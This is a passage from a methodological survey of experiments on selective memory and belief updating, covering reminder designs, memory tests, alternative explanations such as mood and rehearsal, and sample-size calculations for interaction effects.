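Mobius, Rosenblat and Vautrey (2019), in *The Role of Memory in Beliefs Formation*, planned a more direct test. Participants would read two pages of news about a fictional company, each with five facts from the same set of eight, so at least two facts would appear on both pages in slightly different words. Half of the 700 participants would do a three-minute task before stating their beliefs, and the other half would do it at the end. Everyone would then see twelve facts and say which ones they had read. The researchers withdrew the study, so there are no results. The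 recognition test would be easy to add to a reminder experiment, and it could show whether the people who count evidence twice are the ones who fail to recognise it.

### Making the news stand out

A reminder puts the news in front of people just before they answer, perhaps more prominently than when they first saw it. Castagnetti and Schmacker (2021), in *Protecting the Ego*, found that people changed their beliefs less after bad news when it was less noticeable, but only if the news was ego-relevant. A reminder in large red type could therefore give bad news more influence than it had originally. If the reminder raised the movement after bad news from 16 points to 19 and left the movement after good news at 20, the interaction in the worked example would be 9 points instead of 6.

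Double counting tends to hide selective forgetting, and extra prominence can exaggerate it. A neutral control task may not reveal the problem, since Castagnetti and Schmacker found no such effect for news without ego relevance. The safest approach is to reuse the original screen, with the same words, layout and time limit, and to show it also to people measured on the day, just before they answer. The no-reminder group should see a neutral screen for the same length of time, so that both groups have equal time to think.

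The experimenter can test whether the reminder's prominence matters by showing half of the reminder group a plain line of text and the other half a full screen. Both versions contain the same facts, so the two halves should hold the same beliefs on average if everyone reads the reminder. If the full screen changes beliefs more after bad news, the design is measuring attention as well as memory.

### Guessing what the experimenter wants

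Participants who are shown a poor result and immediately asked what they think of their ability may take this as a request to be more modest, and some will comply. If this adds 2 points to the movement after both kinds of news, the interaction stays at 6, but the part of the shortfall after bad news attributed to forgetting rises from 8 to 10, and the part attributed to underweighting falls from 9 to 7. If people feel more pressure to accept criticism than praise, the interaction grows as well.

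Paying for accuracy gives limited protection, because people lose little by misreporting slightly. Making the reminder look routine helps more. For example, researchers can place it in a summary of the first session that also repeats the result of a neutral task. The no-reminder group can receive the same summary without the comparisons.

The main result should come from people who answered once in the late session. Researchers could save money by asking the no-reminder group for a belief, showing them the evidence and asking again. This gives a more precise estimate because each person serves as their own comparison, but it also makes the purpose obvious. Some people will change their answer because they think they should, and others will repeat it to appear consistent. The second answer can still be a useful supplement.

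The experimenter can also measure how much people change their answers to please the researchers. A small random group sees the reminder along with a statement that the researchers expect people to follow the evidence more closely after seeing it again. If this explicit statement moves answers by only 1 point, the much weaker hint in an ordinary reminder is unlikely to explain an 8-point gap between the reminded and unreminded groups. If it moves them by 6, the experimenter should redesign the reminder before concluding anything about memory.

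## Asking people what they remember

A reminder experiment measures how much forgetting changes people's beliefs, but not what they have forgotten. To learn that, researchers have to ask people what news they received. The answers can show whether a memory was lost or altered. They can also reveal selective forgetting that doesn't show up in people's beliefs because they took it into account when forming them.

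### Building the memory test

Memory questions differ in how much help they give. In *free recall*, people describe whatever they remember without a prompt. In *cued recall*, the experimenter mentions the occasion and asks for the result. In *recognition*, people see possible items and pick out the ones they saw before. Researchers who use several of these should start with free recall, because the other questions reveal part of the answer.

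Zimmermann used cued recall with a fixed list of answers. A month after the intelligence test, participants read a reminder that they had learned how they compared with three members of their group. They then said how many of the three they had beaten, or chose "I don't recall". A correct answer earned €2 and "I don't recall" earned nothing. A blind guess among the four possible numbers, zero to three, earns 50 cents on average, so nobody who cared only about money would choose "I don't recall". The incentive to guess makes choosing this option a useful sign of avoidance, but it also means that some correct answers are lucky guesses. A researcher who mainly wants to identify guessers could pay 60 cents for "I don't recall", so that people with no idea earn more by admitting it.

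The direction of mistakes also matters. The simplest score is the number of wins a person remembers minus the true number. Someone who lost all three comparisons can only err upwards, so blind guessing after very bad news looks like flattering memory, while someone who won all three can only err downwards. A safer method is to add the average error of people who won one comparison to that of people who won two. If people pick evenly among the wrong answers, these averages are +2/3 and −2/3, which sum to zero. A total clearly above zero would suggest that people misremember in their own favor.

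### What the Bonn participants remembered

All but one of the participants in Zimmermann's memory test remembered their comparisons about 20 minutes after seeing them. When 118 people took the test again a month later, 91% of those with good news answered correctly, compared with 50% of those with bad news. This 41-point gap has a standard error of 7.5 points, and comparing people of the same rank gives a gap of 40 points.

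Zimmermann's tables also imply how the answers varied with the number of comparisons a person had won.

| Comparisons won | People | Correct | "I don't recall" | Wrong number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28 | 96% | 4% | 0% |
| 2 | 26 | 85% | 4% | 12% |
| 1 | 22 | 77% | 0% | 23% |
| 0 | 42 | 36% | 38% | 26% |

Most of the forgetting happened among people who had lost all three comparisons. Those who had lost two remembered almost as well as those who had won two, and the groups are too small to show whether the difference between them is real.

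Guessing probably makes the gap look smaller than it is. If people who had forgotten but still gave a number chose it at random, one guess should be right for every three that are wrong. The share who remembered would then be 89% after good news and 42% after bad news. But guesses may not be random. People who think well of themselves may guess two or three wins, which is right more often after good news, and this could create a gap even if both groups had forgotten equally. Such guessing is unlikely to explain most of the gap, because equally forgetful groups should also have chosen "I don't recall" about equally often, and 25% did so after bad news compared with 4% after good news.

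People who received bad news remembered 0.27 wins too many on average, while people who received good news remembered 0.02 too many. This is weak evidence that the first group distorted the news in their own favour, because 11 of the 16 people who gave a wrong number after bad news had lost all three comparisons, so any error had to be too high.

### Erased or suppressed

A *suppressed* memory still exists but the person keeps it out of mind, while an *erased* memory is gone. This matters in practice because a good enough reason to remember could bring back a suppressed memory but not an erased one. Zimmermann concluded that people suppress bad news, partly because so many chose "I don't recall". People whose memory had been erased would have done better to guess.

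To check that people guess when they don't remember, Zimmermann gave 45 other participants a neutral task. They looked at a list of 20 three-digit numbers for about a minute. A minute after the list disappeared, they saw four numbers and had to say which one had been on it, with the same payments as before. Only 25 were right, but just one chose "I don't recall", so participants seem to have understood that guessing paid.

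This comparison is less decisive than it looks. A minute after seeing a list, people may have a hunch about the answer that they would no longer have after a month. Also, among people who failed to give the correct number, similar shares chose "I don't recall" after bad news (16 of 32) and good news (two of five). The option may have been more popular after bad news only because more people had forgotten. A closer control would ask people, also after a month, about a neutral result such as the number of heads in three coin tosses.

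Before asking about the comparisons, Zimmermann also paid participants €1 for each part of the first session they could describe. Two of the six parts concerned the intelligence test. People with good news described 1.3 of these on average, and people with bad news described 0.8. For the other four parts, the averages were almost equal, at 1.6 and 1.5. Zimmermann's explanation is that thinking about the test would bring the result to mind, so people who wanted to avoid the result also had to avoid thinking about the test.

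The pattern fits suppression, but the evidence is fragile. Controlling for rank and the Bayesian benchmark reduces the gap for the intelligence parts from 0.55 to 0.34 (standard error 0.19). The pattern could also arise if people with good news enjoyed thinking back to the test and so kept the memory fresh, while people with bad news did nothing to suppress theirs. Asking a group that had taken the test but received no news would help separate these explanations.

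### Paying more for a correct answer

The most direct test raised the prize for a correct answer from €2 to €50. Participants learned of the increase only at the second session, so it could not have affected how they treated the news during the month. After bad news, 77% answered correctly, 27 percentage points more than with the €2 prize (standard error 9). After good news, 85% did, which is not significantly different from the 91% with the €2 prize. The larger prize could not have improved recall if the bad news had left no trace in memory.

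Still, people can give a better answer without remembering the original result. According to Zimmermann's tables, the whole improvement came from people who had lost all three comparisons, whose accuracy rose from 36% to 79%. In the €2 version, 16 of the 42 such people chose "I don't recall". With €50 at stake, people like them would presumably guess. Random guesses would raise the group's accuracy by about 10 points. But someone who vaguely remembers being disappointed, or who reasons that they would have remembered good news, should guess zero. If all 16 had done that, accuracy would have risen by 38 points, nearly all of the 43-point improvement.

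If people worked out their result from a vague sense of disappointment, they hadn't erased the news completely, but it's hard to say how much detail they had kept. Researchers could ask for something people can't work out, such as the order in which they saw the three results. They could also offer €50 for remembering a neutral result, to see how much effort alone improves a weak memory.

Some people may have remembered and given up €2 to avoid typing "0". But they had typed the same number without difficulty on the first day, so this explanation requires their reluctance to have grown over the month. The two versions of the test also ran at different times, in early 2016 and October 2017, so people were not randomly assigned to the larger prize.

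Amelio and Zimmermann report that large stakes also reduced selective memory in an experiment by Gödker and colleagues. But higher payments don't always help people remember what they would rather forget. Saucet and Villeval (2019) had people divide money between themselves and someone else, then tested their memory of the amounts. Paying for accuracy increased correct recall only after generous choices. People's errors also didn't tend to make them look more generous. Remembering being selfish may be more uncomfortable than remembering a test result, or the payment may have been too small to matter.

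### Feedback people recognise but can't recall

Psychologists have found a similar gap between what people store and what they can recall. *Mnemic Neglect*, by Sedikides, Green and colleagues, reviews experiments in which participants read descriptions of behaviour one at a time, then unexpectedly have to write down as many as they can. Some participants read about themselves (for example, "You would borrow other people's belongings without their knowledge"), and others read about a person called Chris. In an early experiment, participants first completed a fake personality test that supposedly predicted how they were likely to behave.

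People recall threatening descriptions of their own behaviour less well than the same descriptions of someone else's. Because the behaviours are identical, the difference can't come from some being more vivid or unusual than others. The difference disappears after an exercise that makes people feel better about themselves, which supports the idea that they are protecting their self-image.

The difference appears in free recall but not in recognition. When people only have to say whether they saw a description before, they do as well with threatening feedback about themselves as with other feedback. So they have stored the threatening feedback but struggle to recall it without help. A researcher using only a recognition test would wrongly conclude that the threat had not affected memory. Zimmermann's question listed the possible answers, but it was not this kind of recognition test, since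 the numbers from 0 to 3 all look familiar.

Sedikides and colleagues argue that people think less deeply about threatening feedback when they first read it, and connect it less to what they already know about themselves, which leaves them fewer ways to recall it later. This probably doesn't explain the forgetting in Bonn, because nearly everyone there still remembered the news after 20 minutes and most of the forgetting happened after that.

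### Telling people that a question is coming

People should be less inclined to suppress bad news if they know they will need the truth. Zimmermann therefore told 115 new participants, after they got their news, that in a month they would have to judge their chance of being in the top half and that accuracy would be important. A letter repeated the message. A month later, bad news still moved their beliefs by 15.8 points, compared with 3.8 points among people who had received no warning, a difference of 12 points (standard error 3.5). Good news moved beliefs by 12.8 points with a warning and 11.1 without.

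These sessions also took place in October 2017, but a smaller version ran alongside the original experiment in early 2016. Its 58 participants learned that they would have to decide whether to enter a competition based on their rank. Bad news still moved their beliefs by 20.5 points a month later, so a change in the kind of student taking part is unlikely to explain the result.

Zimmermann interprets this as evidence that people stop suppressing bad news when self-deception becomes costly. But a warning can also make people rehearse the news or write it down, which would preserve any memory likely to fade. Görgülü (2025), in *Optimal Memory Retention with Learning from Forgetting*, found that people also take steps to remember material unrelated to their self-image. Participants memorised pairs of words for a paid test and could buy extra time to review them. They planned to buy more when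 the review came after a longer gap, and they bought more after doing worse than expected on a practice quiz.

People remembered good news without a warning, which left little room for improvement, so the warning's small effect on good news doesn't show that people suppress bad news. The estimate that the warning helped more after bad news than after good news is also imprecise, at 10.3 points with a standard error of 5.3. The warning's effect shows that people can remember bad news if they have a reason to. To show that they would otherwise have suppressed it, researchers would need to find that the same warning helps less with a neutral result that people normally forget just as fast.

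### Matching each person's memory to their belief

If the same person reports both a memory and a belief, we can estimate how much of their error comes from each. Suppose a strong company's share price rises 60% of the time and a weak company's rises 40% of the time. Each rise then multiplies the odds that the company is strong by 1.5, and each fall divides them by 1.5. An investor who starts at 50% and sees four rises and one fall has seen a net three rises, so the odds should become 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1, a probability of 77%.

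Three days later, the investor remembers three rises and two falls and puts the probability at 56%. Bayes' rule gives 60% for the signals they remember and 77% for the signals they saw. Their total error is 21 points (77 − 56), of which 17 come from memory (77 − 60) and four from updating (60 − 56).

Maier and Quint used these probabilities in an experiment with 291 people in Munich.

1. Participants saw two price movements for a company and chose whether to invest in its shares or in a safe asset. They did this for ten companies.
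2. For each company, they then saw one, three or five more movements, stated the current price to show they had paid attention, and gave the probability that the company was strong.
3. After the last company, they spent ten minutes on an unrelated typing task.
4. Three days later, they saw one more movement for each company, reported how many rises and falls they remembered since investing, and gave the probability again.

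Maier and Quint randomly assigned participants to a *long position*, which profited from rising prices, or a *short position*, which profited from falling ones. The same price history was therefore good news for some and bad news for others. Three days later, people in the long position overstated rises relative to falls more than people in the short position did. Other participants, tested on the first day, showed no such difference, so the bias appeared only after a delay, as it had in Bonn.

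To separate memory from updating, they first estimated how much weight each person gave to the evidence about each company on the first day. In log odds, the model is

belief = weight × (rises − falls) × 0.41

Suppose our investor had a weight of 0.6. If they remembered the lead of three correctly, they would say 67%. Because they remember a lead of one, they would say 56%. Maier and Quint would attribute 10 points of the error to updating (77 − 67) and 11 to memory (67 − 56).

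The investor's answers are the same as before, but the split has changed from 17 and 4 to 11 and 10. As in the reminder design, the split depends on the order, and each source of error counts for more when it comes first. Maier and Quint introduced updating errors first and found that the two sources contributed about equally on average. With the opposite order, memory errors would probably have accounted for more than half, so it seems best to report the split for both orders.

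Memory and updating together explained the average belief almost completely, but they predicted individual answers much less well. In a version of the experiment with an extra memory test on the first day, Maier and Quint calculated beliefs from people's memories and weights. These calculated beliefs explained only 17% of the variation in people's later answers.

Maier and Quint calculated the equal split for everyone together, whether they wanted prices to rise or fall, and the average error was reacting too little to the evidence. So the split also doesn't mean that memory causes half of people's optimism. To explain optimism, researchers would have to calculate the two parts separately for good and bad news and see which differs more.

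People also tended to remember too many movements for companies with only one and too few for companies with five, apparently because they filled in a typical number. Telling them the true total, as Zimmermann did, would avoid this. The payment also encouraged safe answers. A perfect answer won a prize, one mistake left an 80% chance of winning it, and two mistakes left 20%. Someone who is sure about the rises but thinks zero and two falls are equally likely should report one fall, which gives an 80% chance of the prize, compared with 60% for reporting zero or two. Paying only for a fully correct answer removes this incentive.

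### Which question to ask first

Zimmermann measured memory and beliefs in different people. This kept the memory question from influencing beliefs, but it also means we can't tell how much of any one person's error came from forgetting. In the memory group, half of the people who had received bad news remembered it after a month. If people who remembered had kept the original 14.2-point change in belief and everyone else had returned to their prior belief, the average change would have been 7.1 points. The average change in the belief group was 3.8 points, and the gap between the two figures is small enough to be due to chance.

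Forgetting could therefore explain the whole loss. But the average would also be 3.8 points if everyone, including those who remembered the news, had kept 27% of the original change. With separate groups, we can't distinguish these cases because we don't know whether the people whose beliefs recovered are the ones who forgot.

Asking the same people both questions would show this, but it would not fully establish the cause, because people who remember bad news may also care less about their self-image and be more willing to accept the news. The experiment still needs a randomly assigned reminder.

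Asking about memory before beliefs creates another problem, because the question can itself act as a reminder. In the worked example for the reminder design, half of the people remembered their bad news, and it moved the group's average belief by 8 points. If a well-paid memory question raised the share who remember to 77%, as the €50 prize did in Bonn, the average movement would rise to about 12 points. If the movement after good news stayed at 18, the asymmetry would shrink from 10 points to about 6. Maier and Quint always asked about memory first, so they measured beliefs after people had been paid to search their memory. Participants could also base their beliefs on the numbers they had just typed, which may help explain why memories and beliefs matched so well on average.

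Asking about beliefs first can affect what people then report remembering. Someone who has just given themselves a 60% chance of being in the top half may conclude that they won two comparisons. It is probably best to randomise the order and use only the people who stated their belief first to measure how beliefs changed. If both orders produce similar beliefs and memories, the researcher can combine the two groups to estimate the split between forgetting and biased updating.

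A memory test on the first day can also interfere with the later one. Maier and Quint gave 94 people this extra test, and the 87 who returned three days later seemed to remember their earlier answers more than the price movements. Zimmermann's question after 20 minutes may have helped some people remember their comparisons a month later. Giving the early test to a separate group that doesn't take the later one is safer.

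## Ruling out other reasons for better memory of good news

A month after the intelligence test in Bonn, 91% of people who had received good news remembered it, compared with 50% of those who had received bad news. A wish to think well of oneself could explain this gap, but so could being in a good mood when answering, taking in bad results less thoroughly, or talking more about good ones. Researchers usually can't change what people want, so they argue for a motive by ruling out other causes, as Prati and Saucet (2025) point out in *Is motivated memory (just) a matter of mood?*

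### Good moods and good memories

People more easily recall things that match their current mood, an effect psychologists call *mood congruence*. A cheerful person might therefore remember praise better than criticism, even without wanting to. Most people are in a fairly good mood most of the time, and the students who take part in these experiments are more cheerful than average.

Testing people who feel bad can help separate mood from motive as explanations for better memory of good news. If mood is the cause, they should remember bad news better than good, whereas a motive should still lead them to remember good news better.

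Prati and Saucet repeated the Bonn memory experiment in Lyon, adding only film clips before the memory question. At the second session, a month after the news, 294 participants watched about four minutes of scenes from French comedies, neutral scenes, or scenes from *American History X* and *Schindler's List*. They then rated their feelings from 1 (clearly negative) to 9 (clearly positive). The average was 7.6 after the comedies, 5.4 after the neutral scenes and 1.8 after the scenes from the other two films.

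A film clip produces a brief emotion, which may not have the same effect as a lasting mood. Prati and Saucet therefore also surveyed 753 Americans, recruited to match the national population in age, gender and ethnicity. These participants took a shorter intelligence test and received the same kind of news. About ten days later, they described their mood and then recalled the news.

| Group | Remembered good news | Remembered bad news | Gap |
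|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon, comedy | 82% | 71% | 11 points |
| Lyon, neutral film | 89% | 75% | 14 points |
| Lyon, distressing film | 88% | 78% | 10 points |
| US, mood at or above the median | 72% | 65% | 7 points |
| US, mood below the median | 74% | 63% | 11 points |

People remembered good news better in every group, so a good mood can't be the whole explanation. The American result is stronger evidence, because the memory gap among people in a below-median mood has a standard error of 4.7 points, while the gap after the distressing film is not statistically significant on its own.

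Mood could still add to the gap. In Lyon, the distressing film narrowed the gap by 4 points compared with the neutral film, but the standard error is 11, so the true reduction could be as much as 25 points. In the American survey, the gap was slightly smaller among people in a better mood, the opposite of what mood congruence predicts, but the data are also consistent with an effect of up to 9 points in the predicted direction. People below the median for mood were also not necessarily miserable, and Prati and Saucet cite meta-analyses in which the advantage for positive memories disappears among people with a low everyday mood and reverses in clinical depression.

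A related possibility is *mood dependence*, where people recall an event better when they are in the same mood as when it happened. Prati and Saucet think this is an unlikely explanation, because it depends on whether the two moods match and not on whether the news was good. But bad news can itself lower people's mood. In the survey, people who lost all three comparisons rated their feelings at 2.5 out of 5, compared with 4.1 for people who won all three. If both groups were cheerful a month later, only those who got good news would be in the same mood as before. If this explained their better memory, the distressing film should have helped people recall bad news, but 78% remembered it after that film and 75% after the neutral one, a small difference that is also imprecisely estimated.

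Older experiments also help separate mood from motive. Sedikides and colleagues reviewed research in which people recalled threatening feedback less well than other feedback, except after an exercise that made them feel better about themselves. If the exercise also cheered them up, mood congruence predicts that they would have recalled even less of the threatening feedback. A motive to protect their self-image predicts the improvement, because people who feel secure have less need to protect it.

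### Taking in bad news less thoroughly

People may forget bad news sooner because they formed a weaker memory of it at the start, a stage psychologists call *encoding*. In Bonn, nearly everyone still knew their result 20 minutes later, so they had taken it in. But when nearly everyone answers correctly, researchers can't tell whether some memories are stronger than others. If the weaker ones also last 20 minutes, the difference will appear only in later tests.

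Brain recordings can detect differences that an easy memory question misses. In *Optimistic amnesia*, Yao, Lin and Hu (2021) recorded people's brain activity while they learned how common various misfortunes are, then tested them on the same day and again after 24 hours. Good news produced a larger P300, a burst of electrical activity that peaks about 300 milliseconds or more after an event and that psychologists associate with attention and memory. Larger P300s were associated with more accurate memories and larger changes in belief. Participants remembered bad news less accurately than good news, and the optimistic bias in their beliefs grew over the 24 hours. Encoding therefore seems to contribute, but the growth of the bias suggests that something else happens later.

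The experiment used a version of the update task, which can misclassify good news as bad. The P300 also responds to surprise, so a difference in how surprising the good and bad figures were could have affected the recordings.

Weak encoding can also be motivated. Someone may glance at a poor result and quickly look away because they don't want to believe it. Weak encoding is a competing explanation only if bad news would leave a weaker memory even in people who have no wish to disbelieve it, for instance because worry distracts them.

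An experimenter can reduce differences in how well people encode good and bad news by having everyone write two sentences about what their three comparisons suggest. A harder memory question that same day, such as the order of the three results, could then test whether good and bad news left equally strong memories. If they were equally strong that day but a gap appears a month later, the gap arose after encoding.

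### Talking more about successes

People go over their memories, alone and in conversation, and each repetition makes a memory easier to recall. If they enjoy talking about their successes more than their failures, they will remember their successes better, even if they don't want to overestimate how often they succeed.

Conlon (2024), in *Memory Rehearsal and Belief Biases*, tested this by randomly assigning people to talk about their successes or their failures. Participants named courses from school or college in which they had done well or badly, with the number of each fixed in advance. They then discussed three of the successes or three of the failures with a chatbot, and earned more if they engaged seriously.

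A week later, participants recalled 72% of the courses they had discussed and 46% of the others. Conlon also asked them for the probability that a course drawn at random from their original list was a success, which they could have answered perfectly by remembering the list.

| | Discussed successes | Discussed failures |
|---|---|---|
| Successes recalled | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| Failures recalled | 1.9 | 2.8 |
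| Successes as a share of the courses recalled | 63% | 42% |
| Stated chance that a random course was a success | 62% | 45% |

Participants' beliefs were roughly in line with their memories, even though they knew which courses they had discussed. They behaved much like the naive later self in the earlier models, who trusts a biased memory without correcting for the bias.

Conlon also asked participants which courses they would prefer to discuss, and carried out a few participants' choices so that the answers could have real consequences. About 45% chose successes, 10% chose failures and the rest chose a random set. Over half of those who chose successes said they liked thinking about them or wanted to avoid dwelling on failures. Many participants also gave the financial reason that some courses would be easier to discuss well.

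Hardly anyone seemed to be trying to shape their own beliefs. Just before participants chose courses, Conlon warned a random half that they would later earn money for an accurate belief about the list. Only 3% of them mentioned any effect on their later memory or beliefs, and the warning didn't change which courses people chose. Conlon had also fixed the number of successes so that the answer to the question would reveal little about anyone's ability.

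People can end up with flattering beliefs just because they enjoy certain thoughts. This is selective forgetting but not motivated memory, which requires a wish to hold the belief. One conversation would have a modest effect. If discussing successes raises the stated chance by about 8 points and discussing failures lowers it by as much, people's choices of what to discuss would raise the average by about 3 points. But the effect could add up, because people can return to a pleasant result many times in a month.

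Conlon's findings also weaken two pieces of evidence from Bonn that forgetting is motivated. People there remembered bad news better when offered a €50 prize, and the news kept its effect on their beliefs when they knew a question was coming. Conlon argues that these results show people can respond to incentives for accuracy, not that they chose their bias when those incentives were absent. Someone who remembered good results better only because they enjoyed thinking about them could also search their memory harder for €50.

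An experimenter could separate rehearsal from motive by assigning the rehearsal. For example, everyone might spend five minutes a week describing their three comparisons, whatever the result. If people still remember good news better, unequal rehearsal is less likely to be the reason, though they may also think about their results at other times.

The experimenter could also change how useful it is for participants to believe they did well on the test, while keeping the news just as pleasant or unpleasant. For example, the experimenter could tell a random half of participants on the first day that they will later try to convince an interviewer that they did well. If people forget bad news partly to become more confident, this half should forget more of it than the other half. If they just prefer pleasant thoughts, the interview should make little difference, unless preparing for it leads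 them to rehearse their good results.

### Optimism as a cue

One thought can bring related memories to mind. In the neutral-news experiment by Enke and colleagues, a repeated story helped people recall earlier news about companies in which they had no stake. Optimism could be a similar cue. Someone who thinks she is clever may recall her successes first when asked about an intelligence test, because they fit that belief. If so, people who doubt their ability should remember bad news at least as well as good.

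Zimmermann tested this by looking only at people with low priors. The figures below follow from the published estimates.

| Prior chance of being in the top half | Remembered good news | Remembered bad news | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 11 of 13 (85%) | 15 of 25 (60%) | 25 points |
| 50% or above | 38 of 41 (93%) | 17 of 39 (44%) | 49 points |

Even the pessimists remembered good news better, which is evidence against association as the full explanation. But the gap between their recall of good and bad news has a standard error of 14 points, so it could be zero. After adjusting for rank, the gap is 38 points with a standard error of 18. With a looser cutoff for pessimism, a prior below 60%, Zimmermann found a gap of 31 points among 53 people.

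The gap between recall of good and bad news was about twice as large among the more optimistic participants. The two groups' gaps differ by 24 points, with a standard error of about 17, so the difference may be due to chance. We would also expect this difference if optimism helped people recall good news and a motive explained the rest of the gap. Experimenters could test this better by recruiting many more people with low priors.

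The €50 prize improved memory after bad news, but this doesn't show that people had a motive to forget. People search their memory harder when more money is at stake, and a harder search can make up for a missing cue. The prize could therefore improve memory even though it doesn't change which memories fit a person's self-image.

### When a cue and a wish reinforce each other

Maier and Quint varied both association and motive in their experiment with long and short positions. For half of the companies, one story and picture accompanied every price rise and another accompanied every fall. For the other half, each movement had its own story. Three days later, participants saw one last price movement before the memory question, so a repeated story could remind them of earlier movements of the same kind.

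Repeated stories shifted memories in the direction that suited the person's investment. Memories moved with the cue when it favoured the same error as the person's financial interest, and against the cue when the two conflicted. The difference between these situations was statistically significant in two separate tests (p = 0.03 and p = 0.02).

Their model explains how this could happen. People start with a quick guess at how many movements they saw, then put effort into correcting it. For each kind of movement, the share of the initial error that they correct is

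share corrected = *s* / (1 + *s*)

Here *s* is larger when the person cares more about getting that kind of movement right and when it comes to mind more easily. Suppose an investor who profits from rises has forgotten some rises and some falls. Because she cares more about the rises, she corrects her count of rises more than her count of falls, so she remembers the company as doing better than it did.

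In the table, a motive and a repeated story each double *s*. These two influences multiply, so their combined effect depends on the starting value of *s*.

| | No story, no motive | Story only | Motive only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low effort (*s* starts at 0.1) | 9% | 17% | 17% | 29% |
| High effort (*s* starts at 4) | 80% | 89% | 89% | 94% |

With low effort, the story adds 8 points without a motive and 12 with one, so the story and the motive reinforce each other. With high effort, the story adds 9 points without a motive but only 5 with one, because few errors remain to correct. In the model, the motive switches from increasing the story's effect to reducing it when people correct half of the initial error.

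The data partly support this. Maier and Quint measured effort by how close the total number of movements people remembered was to the true total. Cue and motive reinforced each other in both tests among people with low effort by this measure, but there was no significant effect in either test among those with high effort. However, people with poor memories get the total wrong however hard they try, so the measure may reflect ability as much as effort. Each comparison within the two groups involved only about 60 people, and the difference between low and high effort was clear in just one of the two tests. A stronger experiment would assign effort at random, for instance by limiting the time for recall.

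If cues and motives reinforce each other, researchers can't isolate the effect of motive by measuring the effect of association in a neutral experiment and subtracting it. Suppose association alone produces a gap of 5 points, motive alone produces 10, and the two together produce 20. Subtracting 5 leaves 15, but 5 of those points arise only because the cue and the motive occurred together. It is better to vary both in the same experiment and report the results for every combination.

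### Controls that isolate the motive

The long and short positions also make the comparison cleaner, because the same price rise is good news for one person and bad news for another. The news is equally striking and equally well worded for both groups, so the message itself can't explain why people who profited from rises overstated them more. Maier and Quint found this difference even for companies without repeated stories.

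The pattern reversed among people who had put their money in the safe asset. They tended to remember the risky investment as doing worse than it had, which would help them justify turning it down. This unexpected result fits motivated memory well. But because these people chose the safe asset themselves, they may have been more pessimistic about the risky investment from the start, and pessimism could have cued bad memories.

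It is hard to reverse the stakes in this way with intelligence, since almost everyone wants to score well. Instead, experiments usually add a version in which participants receive and later recall the same kind of news about a stranger. If the gap between recall of good and bad news is 40 points for people's own results and 10 for a stranger's, 30 points depend on whose result it is. Those 30 points can't be explained by a feature of the messages that makes bad news harder to remember no matter whom it is about. But people who don't care about a result also have no reason to feel upset by it, look away from it or talk about it, so any of these differences could account for the 30 points instead of motivated forgetting.

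Random assignment of news balances the two groups in ability, usual mood and optimism. Prati and Saucet's main regressions don't adjust for rank, so some of their gap may arise because people who do well on the test also have better memories. In Bonn, a gap of 40 points remained between people of equal rank. Mood could still explain a gap between balanced groups. If everyone is equally cheerful, they may all find good news easier to recall, so the half who happened to receive it would remember more.

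The table shows which explanations each control can exclude. It assumes that chance alone decides the news or the stakes.

| Other explanation for the gap | Reminder group | Random news | Same facts, opposite stakes | Version that isn't ego-relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People remember bad news but now discount it | Yes | No | No | No |
| Better scorers have better memories | No | Yes | Yes | No |
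| The bad messages are less memorable in themselves | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| People are in a good mood when asked | No | No | No | No |
| Unpleasant news gets less attention at the start | No | No | No | No |
| People enjoy going over good news | No | No | No | No |
| Optimism cues good memories | No | No | No | No |

A reminder group excludes only the first explanation, because a reminder has the same effect whatever made people forget the news. In the earlier example, it would have changed beliefs by the same amount whether people forgot because they were cheerful or because they spent the month talking about other things. To exclude the last four explanations, researchers need to induce moods, equalise attention, assign rehearsal or vary the cues.

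A reminder can correct people's beliefs regardless of why they forgot, but the reason affects whether the correction makes them better off. In Conlon's model, people who value a flattering belief for its own sake lose something when they learn the truth, while people who merely enjoyed thinking about their successes are better off because they never wanted to be wrong.

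## Choosing the sample size and fixing the analysis in advance

The main result of these experiments is a difference between two differences, so it combines the errors of four averages. Estimating it therefore requires far more people than comparing two groups.

Suppose an experimenter splits N people equally among the four combinations of good or bad news and reminder or no reminder. If individual belief changes have a standard deviation of σ, each group's average has a variance of 4σ²/N. The four variances add up to 16σ²/N, so the interaction has a standard error of 4σ/√N. Splitting the same N people into just two groups would give a standard error of 2σ/√N. Halving a standard error takes four times as many people, so detecting an interaction takes four times the sample needed to detect a simple difference of the same size.

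*Power* is the chance that a study detects an effect that really exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. An estimate is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, and one estimate in five falls more than 0.84 standard errors below the truth. The true effect therefore has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors from zero, which gives

people needed = 16 × (2.8 × σ / interaction)²

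The standard error in Zimmermann's month-long experiment implies that σ is about 18 percentage points. The table uses this value for the worked example from the reminder design, where a reminder added 8 points to the movement after bad news and 2 after good news.

| What the study has to detect | Size | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| The reminder's effect after bad news | 8 points | 160, all with bad news |
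| The interaction, if the reminder does nothing after good news | 8 points | 640 |
| The interaction, if the reminder adds 2 points after good news | 6 points | 1,130 |

Researchers often overlook that testing whether an effect shrinks takes more people than detecting the effect. The methods blog Data Colada describes papers that first show an effect and then show that a change in conditions removes it. If the first study had 80% power, a second study with as many people per group has only 51%. If the change removes 70% of the effect instead of all of it, the second study needs four times as many people per group as the first to reach 80% power.

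Gelman (2023) derives the figure in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* by assuming that the interaction is half the size of the average effect. Under this assumption, a study with 80% power for the average effect has 10% power for the interaction, and the interaction estimates that reach significance are on average more than three times too large. If forgetting is strongly selective, the interaction should be larger than half the average effect, but researchers can't count on that.

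### Repeating the Bonn experiment

Zimmermann estimated an interaction of 10.7 points, with a standard error of 4.4, from 286 people. If the true effect is 10.7 points, a replication with the same sample size would detect it about 68% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting the effect would require about 380 people, or about 1,500 if the true effect is half as large.

A sample of 1,500 people would be expensive. *Motivated Procrastination* (Cordes, Friedrichsen and Schudy, 2024) reports a study with two kinds of news and two reminder conditions. Participants had to complete a tedious transcription task of unknown length and received a partly random signal about how long it would be. Two weeks later, some of them saw the signal again before stating their beliefs. Participants earned about €17 on average, so payments alone for 1,500 people would cost roughly €26,000.

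Making the four groups equal in size would reduce the required sample from 380 to about 355. Controlling for each person's rank and Bayesian benchmark reduced Zimmermann's standard error from 4.4 to 4.1, about as much as adding 15% more participants would. Stronger news may help more. Among the 143 people whose three comparisons all pointed the same way, the interaction was 3.4 standard errors from zero, compared with 2.4 in the full sample, which was twice as large. Using a signal that is right nine times in ten might therefore be a better use of the budget than adding several hundred participants.

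### Why a first estimate is probably too large

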